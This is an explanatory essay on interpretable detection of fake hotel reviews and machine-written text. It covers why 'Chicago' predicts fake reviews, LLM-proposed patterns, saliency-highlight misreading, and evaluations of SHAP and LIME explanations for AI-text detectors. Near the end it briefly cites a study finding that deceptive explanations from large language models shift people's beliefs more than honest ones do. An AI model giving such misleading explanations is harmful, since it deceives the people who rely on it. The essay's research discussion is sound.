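The models were given the words but not the reviews, and some of the patterns they proposed look like bad guesses. In a hotel review, "helpful" usually describes the staff, not the reviewer's motives. "Priceline" may be a dataset artifact, because some of the genuine unfavourable reviews came from Priceline's own site, or it could be a real sign that the reviewer booked a room there. Counting the word in the TripAdvisor reviews alone would help to tell which.

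To test the nine patterns, Qu and colleagues asked each model to classify all 1,600 reviews, first without the patterns and then with them in the prompt. They used small or mid-range models from 2024 and 2025. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Accuracy without patterns | Accuracy with patterns | Share labelled fake without patterns | Share labelled fake with patterns |
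|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1% | 67.8% | 21.0% | 27.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 69.6% | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| Nova Pro | 55.1% | 59.6% | 14.3% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.9% | 66.0% | 22.4% | 26.4% |

With the patterns, accuracy rose by 2 to 5 percentage points in every model. Qu and colleagues take this as evidence that the patterns are real and not hallucinated. Without the patterns, the models' accuracies were all above 50 per cent, but Qu and colleagues say they were no better than random guessing, based on an average F1 of 0.48. F1 was low because the models labelled too few reviews fake.

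The patterns may have helped simply by making the models more suspicious, since half of the reviews are fake. GPT-5 mini labelled 98 more reviews fake with the patterns than without them, and it caught 70 more fakes. Telling the models only that half of the reviews were fake might have helped as much.

Another of their experiments partly answers this objection. They had Haiku 4.5 come up with patterns in two other ways, from its general knowledge and from a sample of 30 genuine and 30 fake reviews, and repeated the test:

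| Source of the patterns | Accuracy | F1 | Share labelled fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patterns | 66.9% | 0.594 | 31.5% |
| General knowledge | 59.9% | 0.575 | 44.4% |
| Sample of 60 reviews | 62.7% | 0.556 | 34.1% |
| Predictive words | 69.6% | 0.658 | 38.8% |

Advice drawn from the model's general knowledge of fake reviews made it much more likely to label these reviews fake, but less accurate than it was with no advice. The content of the patterns therefore matters, since labeling more reviews fake is not enough to improve accuracy.

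The comparison with sampled reviews is less fair because the predictive words summarize all 1,600 labelled reviews, while the sample contains 60. The words also came from the same reviews used to test the models. Nine short descriptions can't contain the details of 1,600 reviews, so this overlap probably has little effect on the overall result, but a cleaner test would derive the words from one half of the reviews and classify the other half.

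Even with the patterns, the best model's F1 was 0.658, far below the 0.88 of the logistic regression on word counts. The nine descriptions therefore leave out most of what separates the two classes. Because the models always received all nine together, the gains can't be credited to the pattern about place and brand names, which covers "Chicago". Dropping one pattern at a time would show whether that one contributes anything.

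### Hotels in other cities

Qu and colleagues tested whether city names also mark fake reviews of hotels outside Chicago, using 240 genuine and 240 fake reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. When they trained a classifier on those reviews, the names of the cities were again among the strongest signs of a fake. This is the best evidence that the association goes beyond the original 20 hotels.

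They also trained three logistic regressions on the Chicago reviews and tested them on the other cities. One used words, one used the nine patterns, and one used both. To turn a pattern into a number, they gave the language model Gemma-7b the instruction to write a hotel review with that pattern, then calculated how probable the actual review was as a continuation:

P(review | pattern) = P(w₁ | pattern) × P(w₂ | pattern, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | pattern, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

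| Features | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.740 | 0.836 | 0.596 | 0.696 |
| Patterns | 0.717 | 0.669 | 0.858 | 0.752 |
| Words and patterns | 0.779 | 0.860 | 0.667 | 0.751 |

Qu and colleagues conclude that the patterns transfer better than the words, but only F1 supports this, not accuracy. With patterns alone, the classifier got 344 of the 480 reviews right, 11 fewer than with words alone. Its F1 was higher because it labelled 64 per cent of the reviews fake, which tends to raise F1. Labelling every review fake would give an F1 of 0.667. The result for patterns and words combined is more impressive, with 374 right, though 19 more than words alone is not a large margin.

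The nine numbers are also doubtful measures of the nine patterns. The formula multiplies one probability per word, so if every word had a probability of 0.1, a 100-word review would score 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and a 200-word review 10⁻²⁰⁰, whatever the pattern. All nine numbers depend heavily on the review's length and on how predictable its prose is, either of which could differ between paid workers and travellers. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are approximate and argue that any improvement serves their purpose. But an improvement due to predictability would not be evidence for the patterns. The obvious control is to divide each score by the review's probability under a plain instruction to write a hotel review.

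A simpler way to apply the "Chicago" cue to other cities is to replace each hotel's city with the same placeholder and retrain the word classifier. If the retrained classifier recovers most of the 19 reviews, the language models added little to the predictions, even if their descriptions are useful to readers.

Word classifiers can transfer fairly well even without this. Li, Ott and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam*, trained one on reviews of Chicago hotels. Its accuracy was 79.9 per cent on New York hotels and 78.5 per cent on Chicago restaurants, but only 55.0 per cent on doctors. So the cues extend beyond one city, but not to every kind of fake review.

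Paid crowd workers wrote the fakes in all these tests, so changing the hotels did not change the writing task or the difference between the writers of fake and real reviews. If workers in the Houston study also copied the name they were given, city names would mark fakes there for the same uninteresting reason.

### Hypotheses from texts instead of words

Researchers have developed other ways to turn a classifier's features into hypotheses. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) traces a growing literature on this in economics and computer science, including work by Ludwig and Mullainathan from 2024, and argues for generating many hypotheses and testing all of them. One method in this literature is HypotheSAEs, which Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes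 its three steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder turns each text into a list of feature activations, most of them zero.
2. A statistical model such as the lasso picks the features that best predict the label.
3. For each of these, a language model compares texts that activate the feature strongly with texts that don't activate it at all, and describes the difference in a sentence.

The last step addresses a weakness in Qu and colleagues' method. A model that processes whole reviews can detect that "helpful" describes the staff, or that "Chicago" mostly occurs inside a hotel's name. The features can also represent something that no single word expresses. But a description of a feature is still a conjecture, and a researcher has to test it on new texts, as with the nine patterns.

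Sparse autoencoders may be unnecessary for explaining "Chicago". *Position* (2025) argues that their advantage is in listing concepts nobody has thought of, while many other methods work well for known concepts. A researcher who already suspects that hotel names explain the pattern can count them.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation* adds a way to hold other variables constant when choosing the features. With hotel reviews, a researcher could compare fake and genuine reviews of the same hotel with the same star rating. This would remove patterns that come only from differences in hotels or ratings. But neither group of writers wrote both kinds of review, so no statistical method can separate the effect of who wrote a review from the effect of its being fake. That would require different data.

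### Fakes and truths by other writers

*A Tangled Web*, by Salvetti, Lowe and Martin, provides some of that data. Mechanical Turk workers wrote both the genuine and the fake reviews. They first reviewed a hotel or an electronic product they knew, then lied about the same one by reversing their opinion. They also invented reviews of hotels and products they had no experience of, given only a web address.

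| Reviews to separate | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ott and colleagues' genuine and fake reviews | 88% |
| Truthful and invented hotel reviews, all by paid workers | 67% |
| Truthful reviews and lies about the same hotels and products | 43% or 51%, depending on the classifier |

Salvetti and colleagues conclude that most of the high accuracy on the Chicago data comes from differences between the writers. The 21-point drop supports this, but part of it could be due to their smaller collection, which had only 229 truthful hotel reviews. The score of 43 per cent is strange, because random guessing should score about 50. This may be because each truthful review had a matching false one about the same product. If the truthful review was in the training data and the false one was in the test data, words describing the product would have led the classifier to the wrong label.

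The remaining 67 per cent fits the idea that a writer's lack of knowledge shows in a review, since invented reviews were easier to detect than lies about a familiar hotel. But the truthful writers supplied their own web addresses, while those who invented reviews were given theirs, so the task still differed. It is also unknown what "Chicago" contributed. The equivalent test would count how often each review names its own hotel's city.

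Li and colleagues collected fakes that could help more to explain "Chicago". They asked 14 hotel employees to write ten favourable reviews each of their own hotel and ten unfavourable ones of its biggest local competitor. Employees have a motive to promote the brand and know their hotel in detail. Their favourable fakes did not lack spatial terms and contained more nouns and adjectives than real customers' reviews. These favourable fakes should therefore name the city often if fake reviewers do so to emphasise the brand, and rarely if they do so because they lack detail. Li and colleagues don't report how often the fakes name the city, but anyone with the data could count.

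The employees' reviews of competitors did lack spatial detail. If "Chicago" is more common in those reviews than in the same 14 employees' reviews of their own hotels, that would support missing detail over promotion as the explanation. Some doubt would remain, because the employees' goal differed between the two sets of reviews, as did their knowledge of the hotels.

A word classifier distinguished fake reviews by employees from fake reviews by paid Mechanical Turk workers with 76 per cent accuracy. Each employee wrote 20 reviews, so the classifier may have learned some individual habits. The result is still a reason not to generalize about how "fake reviewers" write from Mechanical Turk workers, who are only one group among several.

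The Chicago reviews may also be an unrepresentative sample. In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) trained classifiers on the favourable reviews from 2011 and tested them on Yelp reviews of the same 20 hotels. Accuracy was about 53 per cent. Since the hotels were the same, a change of city can't explain the failure. In the Yelp data, "fake" means that Yelp's secret filter had removed the review, and Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that the filter relies more on reviewers' behaviour than on their words. Some honest reviews were probably mislabelled. But a classifier trained on Yelp's own labels reached 68 per cent, so the two classes did differ in wording, though not in the same way as in the Chicago data.

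### An experiment on the city's name

To find out why "Chicago" marks a fake review, researchers would have to separately vary the factor behind each of the four explanations. They could recruit people who have recently stayed at a Chicago hotel and ask each person to write an honest review of it and an invented review of another Chicago hotel, which rules out differences between writers. Participants should write the reviews on a mock website that already shows the hotel's name, as TripAdvisor does.

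The instructions for both reviews would then vary at random:

| What varies | Expected result if this explains "Chicago" |
|---|---|
| The task shows "The James Chicago" or just "The James" | The city's name is rarer with the short version, in honest reviews too |
| Writers of fakes get a page of local details, or none | The name is rarer among those with the details |
| Writers of fakes have to promote the hotel, or only to pass as a guest | The name is more common among those promoting it |

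The page of details should not contain the word "Chicago", because writers may copy it from there. The last comparison can show that brand emphasis is a strategy only if the instruction to promote the hotel leaves out the hotel's name. Otherwise, writers may use the name just because the instruction did.

Such an experiment needn't be large. If the city's name appears in 50 per cent of the reviews under one condition and 30 per cent under the other, about 90 reviews per condition give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Detecting a fall from 50 to 40 per cent takes about 380 per condition, slightly fewer than the 400 fakes that Ott and colleagues collected in two weeks in 2011.

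## How readers interpret highlighted words

Readers who see "Chicago" highlighted in a hotel review get a colour and perhaps a number, but no explanation of why the word matters, so they supply their own. They also misjudge the colours before they look for reasons.

### Word length, repetition and neighbouring words

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from online reviews. Each word had a background in a random shade of red, but the workers believed that a darker shade meant the word had mattered more to a sentiment classifier. They rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the classifier, on a scale from 1 to 7.

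The ratings depended mostly on the shade, though they should have depended only on it. At the same shade, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise was probably because longer words have a larger red area. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and ratings rose gradually over the 150 sentences. Strongly positive or negative words also got higher ratings, which suggests that people mixed in their own view of what matters. One worker gave a full stop only a 3 "even though the AI coded it as red color".

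In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia, using random shades for 64 people and real SHAP scores for the other 36. The table gives F statistics for the random shades in both studies. These measure how strong the statistical evidence is for each influence and aren't points on the rating scale.

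| Influence on the rating | Reviews (2022) | Wikipedia (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Shade of the word | 728.9 | 580.9 |
| Word length | 4.2 | 16.4 |
| Number of sentences already seen | 2.1 | 22.0 |
| Sentence length | 1.8 | 0.0 (not significant) |

A 2023 study also tested whether the shade of a neighbouring word affects how important a word seems. With random shades, a darker word on the left made the rated word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, as in "New York", and less important if they were unrelated. When the shades came from SHAP scores, the effect within phrases came from the word on the right instead. Two of the three significant results with random shades were borderline (p = 0.038 and 0.049). Neighbouring words probably influence readers, but the direction of the effect is unsettled.

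Schuff and colleagues ran two more studies. One used a fact-checking task in German with 25 people, and again found effects of word length, sentence length and repetition. The other used real integrated-gradients scores with 60 people, and of those three effects, only that of word length reappeared. Drawing a bar for each word instead of colouring its background removed that effect, since every bar has the same width.

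The distortions affect readers much less than the shade does, so a reader will rarely mistake the palest word for the darkest. They matter more when two words have similar scores. In "the James Chicago Hotel", for example, a reader's impression of "Chicago" could depend partly on the colour of "James". Both studies are a few years old, but they concern how people read coloured text, so better classifiers would not solve the problem.

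### Reasons that readers invent

Qu and colleagues used language models to conjecture nine patterns behind the predictive words in the Chicago reviews. In 2025 they also gave 220 crowd workers a deception detection task. Workers who had received the conjectured patterns were significantly better at spotting fakes without a classifier's help than workers who had seen only the predictive words. The team's later paper doesn't give the size of the difference.

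They then interviewed eight people. Each had judged four genuine and four fake reviews with the help of a classifier's label and highlighted words, and had also done the task with a conjectured pattern attached to each word. All eight said the words alone confused them, and one "couldn't imagine why those words were highlighted". Some ignored the highlights. Others made up reasons, which varied from person to person and had no basis in how the classifier worked.

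Given the patterns, all eight participants began to reason about writing habits instead of single words. Seven accepted the patterns that fitted their own ideas about fake reviews and rejected the rest. Qu and colleagues call this calibrated trust, but trust is calibrated only if people accept the right explanations more often than the wrong ones. The interviews didn't measure that, so the participants may just have accepted whatever matched their existing beliefs.

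The paper also describes the participants as comparing their reasoning with the model's. But the classifier was a logistic regression, which has no rule about "prominent place or brand names". That wording was a language model's guess about the reviews. Participants who agreed with the guess might have been right about the reviews, but it doesn't necessarily describe anything the classifier computes.

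Neighbouring words sometimes supply the missing reason, though they don't for "Chicago". "Problems", for example, can be a sign of a good review because people write "no problems". In *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied words like this, whose associations seem backwards, and reported that their explanations helped in a study with 300 crowd workers.

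### Explaining detectors of AI-written text

Most people can guess why "terrible" marks a bad film review, but few know which words should mark a text as machine-written. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) therefore tested explanations of machine-text detectors in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*. They used three detectors, with accuracies of 99, 92 and 74 per cent, and 305 answers to questions, each 50 to 150 words long, some written by people and some by ChatGPT.

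One study compared LIME, Partition SHAP and Anchors. Anchors produces rules instead of scores. An example is "if the text contains 'delve', the detector will label it 'machine' in 70 per cent of cases".

One test of faithfulness mixed random sentences from human and ChatGPT answers into new documents. If a detector labelled a mixture "machine", a faithful explanation method should usually give its top score to a word from a ChatGPT sentence. A second test masked up to ten of the highest-scoring words and measured how far the detector's accuracy fell on texts it had classified correctly.

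To test stability, they repeated each explanation five times and compared explanations before and after a small edit that left the label unchanged. They also had a language model rewrite the end of a text until the label flipped, then checked whether the new ending scored higher than the unchanged beginning. In the agreement figures below, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

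| Test | Random scores | LIME | Anchors | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top word came from the expected kind of sentence | 0.565 | 0.546 | 0.589 | 0.692 |
| Fall in accuracy after masking, in points | 51.2 | 46.9 | 28.3 | 50.4 |
| Agreement between repeated runs | −0.167 | 0.136 | 0.160 | 0.695 |
| Agreement after a small edit | −0.139 | 0.394 | 0.210 | 0.596 |
| New ending scored higher than the beginning | 0.498 | 0.587 | 0.289 | 0.774 |

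Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that SHAP was the most faithful and most stable method. The evidence on stability is strong, though Partition SHAP groups words in a fixed way and so always gives identical scores for the two deterministic detectors. The evidence on faithfulness is more mixed. SHAP did best on the test with mixed documents, but masking its top ten words had no more effect than masking ten random ones. In the master's thesis behind the paper, *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger (2024) reported that SHAP beat random scores on both faithfulness tests, but the paper's figures don't support this. Masked texts may also be unusual inputs for a detector, whichever words are missing.

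#### What users learned from the explanations

For the user study, they recruited 36 computer science students, 27 of whom had never worked with explanation methods. Each student saw one detector and one explanation method, in four steps:

1. The student read a set of texts with the detector's decisions.
2. The student predicted the detector's decisions on a second set.
3. The student saw explanations for the first set and rated them.
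4. The student predicted the decisions on the second set again.

The students had to predict the detector's output, whether or not it was correct. Schoenegger and colleagues matched each text in the second set to one in the first with a similar explanation, so that the students had a fair chance of applying what they had learned. The ratings run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| | LIME | Anchors | SHAP |
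|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions before explanations | 74.1% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Correct predictions after explanations | 64.4% | 69.9% | 77.8% |
| "I understand why the detector decided this way" | 3.60 | 2.57 | 3.06 |
| "I better understand how the detector works" | 3.37 | 2.48 | 2.86 |
| "This will help me predict the detector" | 3.31 | 2.51 | 2.84 |

Students who saw LIME explanations gave them the highest ratings on all three questions, but then predicted the detector's output less accurately than before. Twelve students made 18 predictions each, and the number they got right fell from 160 to 139 out of 216. This fall was significant (p = 0.006), while the small gains with SHAP and Anchors were not. The significance test treats all 216 predictions as independent, although each student made several, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears. The study also had no group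 that predicted twice without seeing explanations, so we don't know how much accuracy changes on a second attempt anyway. But the fall appeared with all three detectors, and neither SHAP nor Anchors produced a similar one.

The result shows that people can feel informed without being informed. If Schoenegger and colleagues had collected only ratings, as is common in evaluations, they would have recommended the method that did the most harm. The result doesn't prove that people prefer unfaithful explanations, because no student compared two methods and the displays differed. LIME showed only the ten most influential words, while SHAP coloured every word. Ten words may look like a simple rule that readers can apply to the next text. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that explanation length played a part, but they didn't test this.

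SHAP scored best on most of the automated tests, but its users barely improved at predicting the detector's decisions. An explanation can accurately describe one decision without helping readers predict the next, especially if the detector combines many weak signals.

#### A later study with hate speech

In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) had eight people rate explanations of 100 hate speech classifications for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness. They saw either the bare label from a BERT classifier or one of three kinds of explanation written by a GPT model. The GPT model wrote the first kind without the label or SHAP scores, the second with the label, and the third with both. All three kinds got higher ratings than the bare label. When the label was wrong, trust was still 96 to 98 per cent as high as when it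 was correct.

Aziz also compared people's ratings with a score meant to represent true faithfulness and found almost no correlation (r below 0.03). Aziz concludes that people could not tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, but the score was based on words that human annotators had marked as the reasons for a label, so it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The finding about trust doesn't depend on this score, but it comes from only eight raters and is not a replication of the study of AI-text detectors.

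### Sentences written from SHAP values

Developers increasingly pass the scores to a language model and show users its summary. *NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-text detector of the same name that works this way. The detector calculates 22 features of a text, including average word length, the share of clichés and the output of another detector. An XGBoost model turns them into a probability, and SHAP divides the result among the features.

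The language model, Gemma 4, then receives the text, the label, the probability, and the values and SHAP scores of the strongest features on each side. It also gets a glossary that describes which values of each feature usually push this detector towards "AI" or "human". The instructions are stricter than in most such systems. The model has to:

- explain each feature in one or two sentences, without inventing data or causes;
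- follow the SHAP score if it conflicts with the glossary;
- describe the evidence as an influence on this detector, and never as proof of who wrote the text;
- state in the summary that the label does not determine true authorship.

Two other language models checked 500 explanations against the scores. One rated 98.6 per cent of them faithful and the other 94.5 per cent. The published rates imply that the judges rejected about 30 explanations between them but agreed on only about two of those. (Their agreement beyond chance, Cohen's kappa, was 0.103.) They therefore can't be relied on to identify the bad explanations. One judge belongs to the same model family as the explainer. No people took part, so it is unknown what readers conclude from the explanations.

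Even sentences that match the SHAP scores can suggest more than the scores contain. A prompt for an explanation of how the feature values "support the final label" encourages answers that give reasons, but a SHAP score is only the amount a feature added to or subtracted from the classifier's output. "Longer words raised the AI score" would be a fair summary, whereas "The formal vocabulary is typical of a chatbot" adds claims about style and about chatbots. Feature names can also mislead readers, since the cliché feature only counts matches with a list.

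Brief explanations also oversimplify complicated rules. According to the glossary, an average sentence length below about 20 tokens pushes the detector towards "AI", 20 to 27 towards "human", and 29 to 36 towards "AI" again. A student who reads that short sentences counted against an essay might reasonably lengthen them and could end up in the second "AI" range. If the strongest feature is the other detector's output, the explanation doesn't show why that detector gave its score. That detector gave 27.6 per cent of the human texts in the data a score of at least 0.5.

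NotAI.AI also lets users subtract a feature's SHAP score from the detector's logit. Suppose the logit is 1.5, which is a probability of 0.82, and the share of clichés has a SHAP score of +2.0. Subtracting that score gives a logit of −0.5, or a probability of 0.38, so the label appears to flip. But the software doesn't run the detector again, and removing the clichés from the text could have a different effect. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues put a warning about this next to the adjusted figure.

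These constraints matter because fluent explanations can persuade people of false things. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. NotAI.AI isn't trying to deceive anyone, but its readers can't tell from a written explanation alone whether it matches the scores. Showing the scores next to the explanation at least lets them check.

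### Charts in right-to-left scripts

Display errors can prevent readers from interpreting an explanation at all. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* reports that the standard SHAP and LIME charts garble Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew text. The scores are correct, but the plotting library Matplotlib draws the letters in the wrong order and fails to join them in Urdu, Arabic and Persian.

The test used 200 high-scoring words per language. Character-recognition software read each label back. The error rate is the number of corrections needed divided by the word's length.

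| Language | Standard chart | Corrected chart |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.013 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.009 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.136 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.361 |

The remaining errors for Hebrew and Urdu are about as many as the recognition software makes on correctly drawn words. The paper concludes that a reader could not recover the words from the standard charts. But people can sometimes read words that software cannot, and someone fluent in Hebrew might decipher a reversed word. The conclusion is more plausible for Urdu, whose letters slope and connect.

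These figures are for Matplotlib 3.10.8. Version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, fixed the default display for Arabic and Persian but broke the workaround that many programmers had adopted, which now reverses the text without an error message. Content moderators working in these languages should therefore check that the words on the chart match the words in the post.

### The case for showing explanations anyway

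Word scores can be very useful to people looking for faults in a classifier, even if they aren't useful to ordinary users. People could see that "Posting" was a bad reason to classify a message without having a theory of atheist writing. Schoenegger and colleagues advise against showing such explanations to untrained users but recommend SHAP for inspecting models and datasets.

A better argument for showing highlighted words to the people affected is that a label alone gives them nothing specific to contest. If a student learns that an essay's label depended on a long quotation, or on a template the whole class had to use, the student can object to that and test the objection by removing the passage and running the detector again. This works even if the explanation is imperfect, because the second run shows whether the label changes without the passage.

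Explanations can make people trust wrong labels. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that feature-based explanations did not improve people's decisions and led them to rely too much on incorrect predictions. Showing similar examples instead reduced this overreliance. A detector could show human-written texts that it had mislabelled for similar reasons, which would remind readers that such mistakes happen.

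### One highlighted word and one author

Suppose a teacher runs 200 essays through a detector and 20 of them are machine-written. In its own test, NotAI.AI caught 96.4 per cent of AI texts and mislabelled 5.3 per cent of human texts as AI. At those rates it would flag about 19 of the machine-written essays and 10 of the 180 human ones, so about a third of the students whose essays were flagged would be innocent. These rates are optimistic, because the test texts came from the same collection as the training texts.

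Highlighted words don't improve these odds. SHAP scores divide up an output the teacher has already seen, so treating "probably AI" and "contains suspicious words" as two pieces of evidence counts the same evidence twice. The highlights can, however, give the teacher good reason to discount the label if they show that it depends on the assignment's own wording. An exception is a phrase that is evidence by itself, such as a chatbot's apology left in the middle of an essay, but it would be equally strong evidence without a detector.

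The teacher may fairly conclude that the detector's output probably depended on the word, given the rest of the essay and the baseline used. That is a reason to ask the student about the passage, but establishing who wrote it requires other evidence, such as drafts, the document's editing history or a conversation about the argument. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues warn that students and non-native writers are particularly vulnerable to detectors' errors, so the same word may deserve less weight for some authors than for others.

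A content moderator is in a better position, because hate speech depends largely on what a post means and the moderator can read the post. If the classifier highlights a slur, the moderator can check whether the writer is using it, quoting it or objecting to it. The highlight saves time in a long post if the moderator also reads the words around it.

An investigator can't use highlighted words to check a witness statement for lies, because no word is a dependable sign of lying. If an explanation highlights "our" in "we left our car at the station", the investigator learns only that the word influenced the classifier's prediction. The useful part of the sentence is the claim that the car was left at the station. Someone can check that claim, and it would be worth checking even if no words were highlighted.
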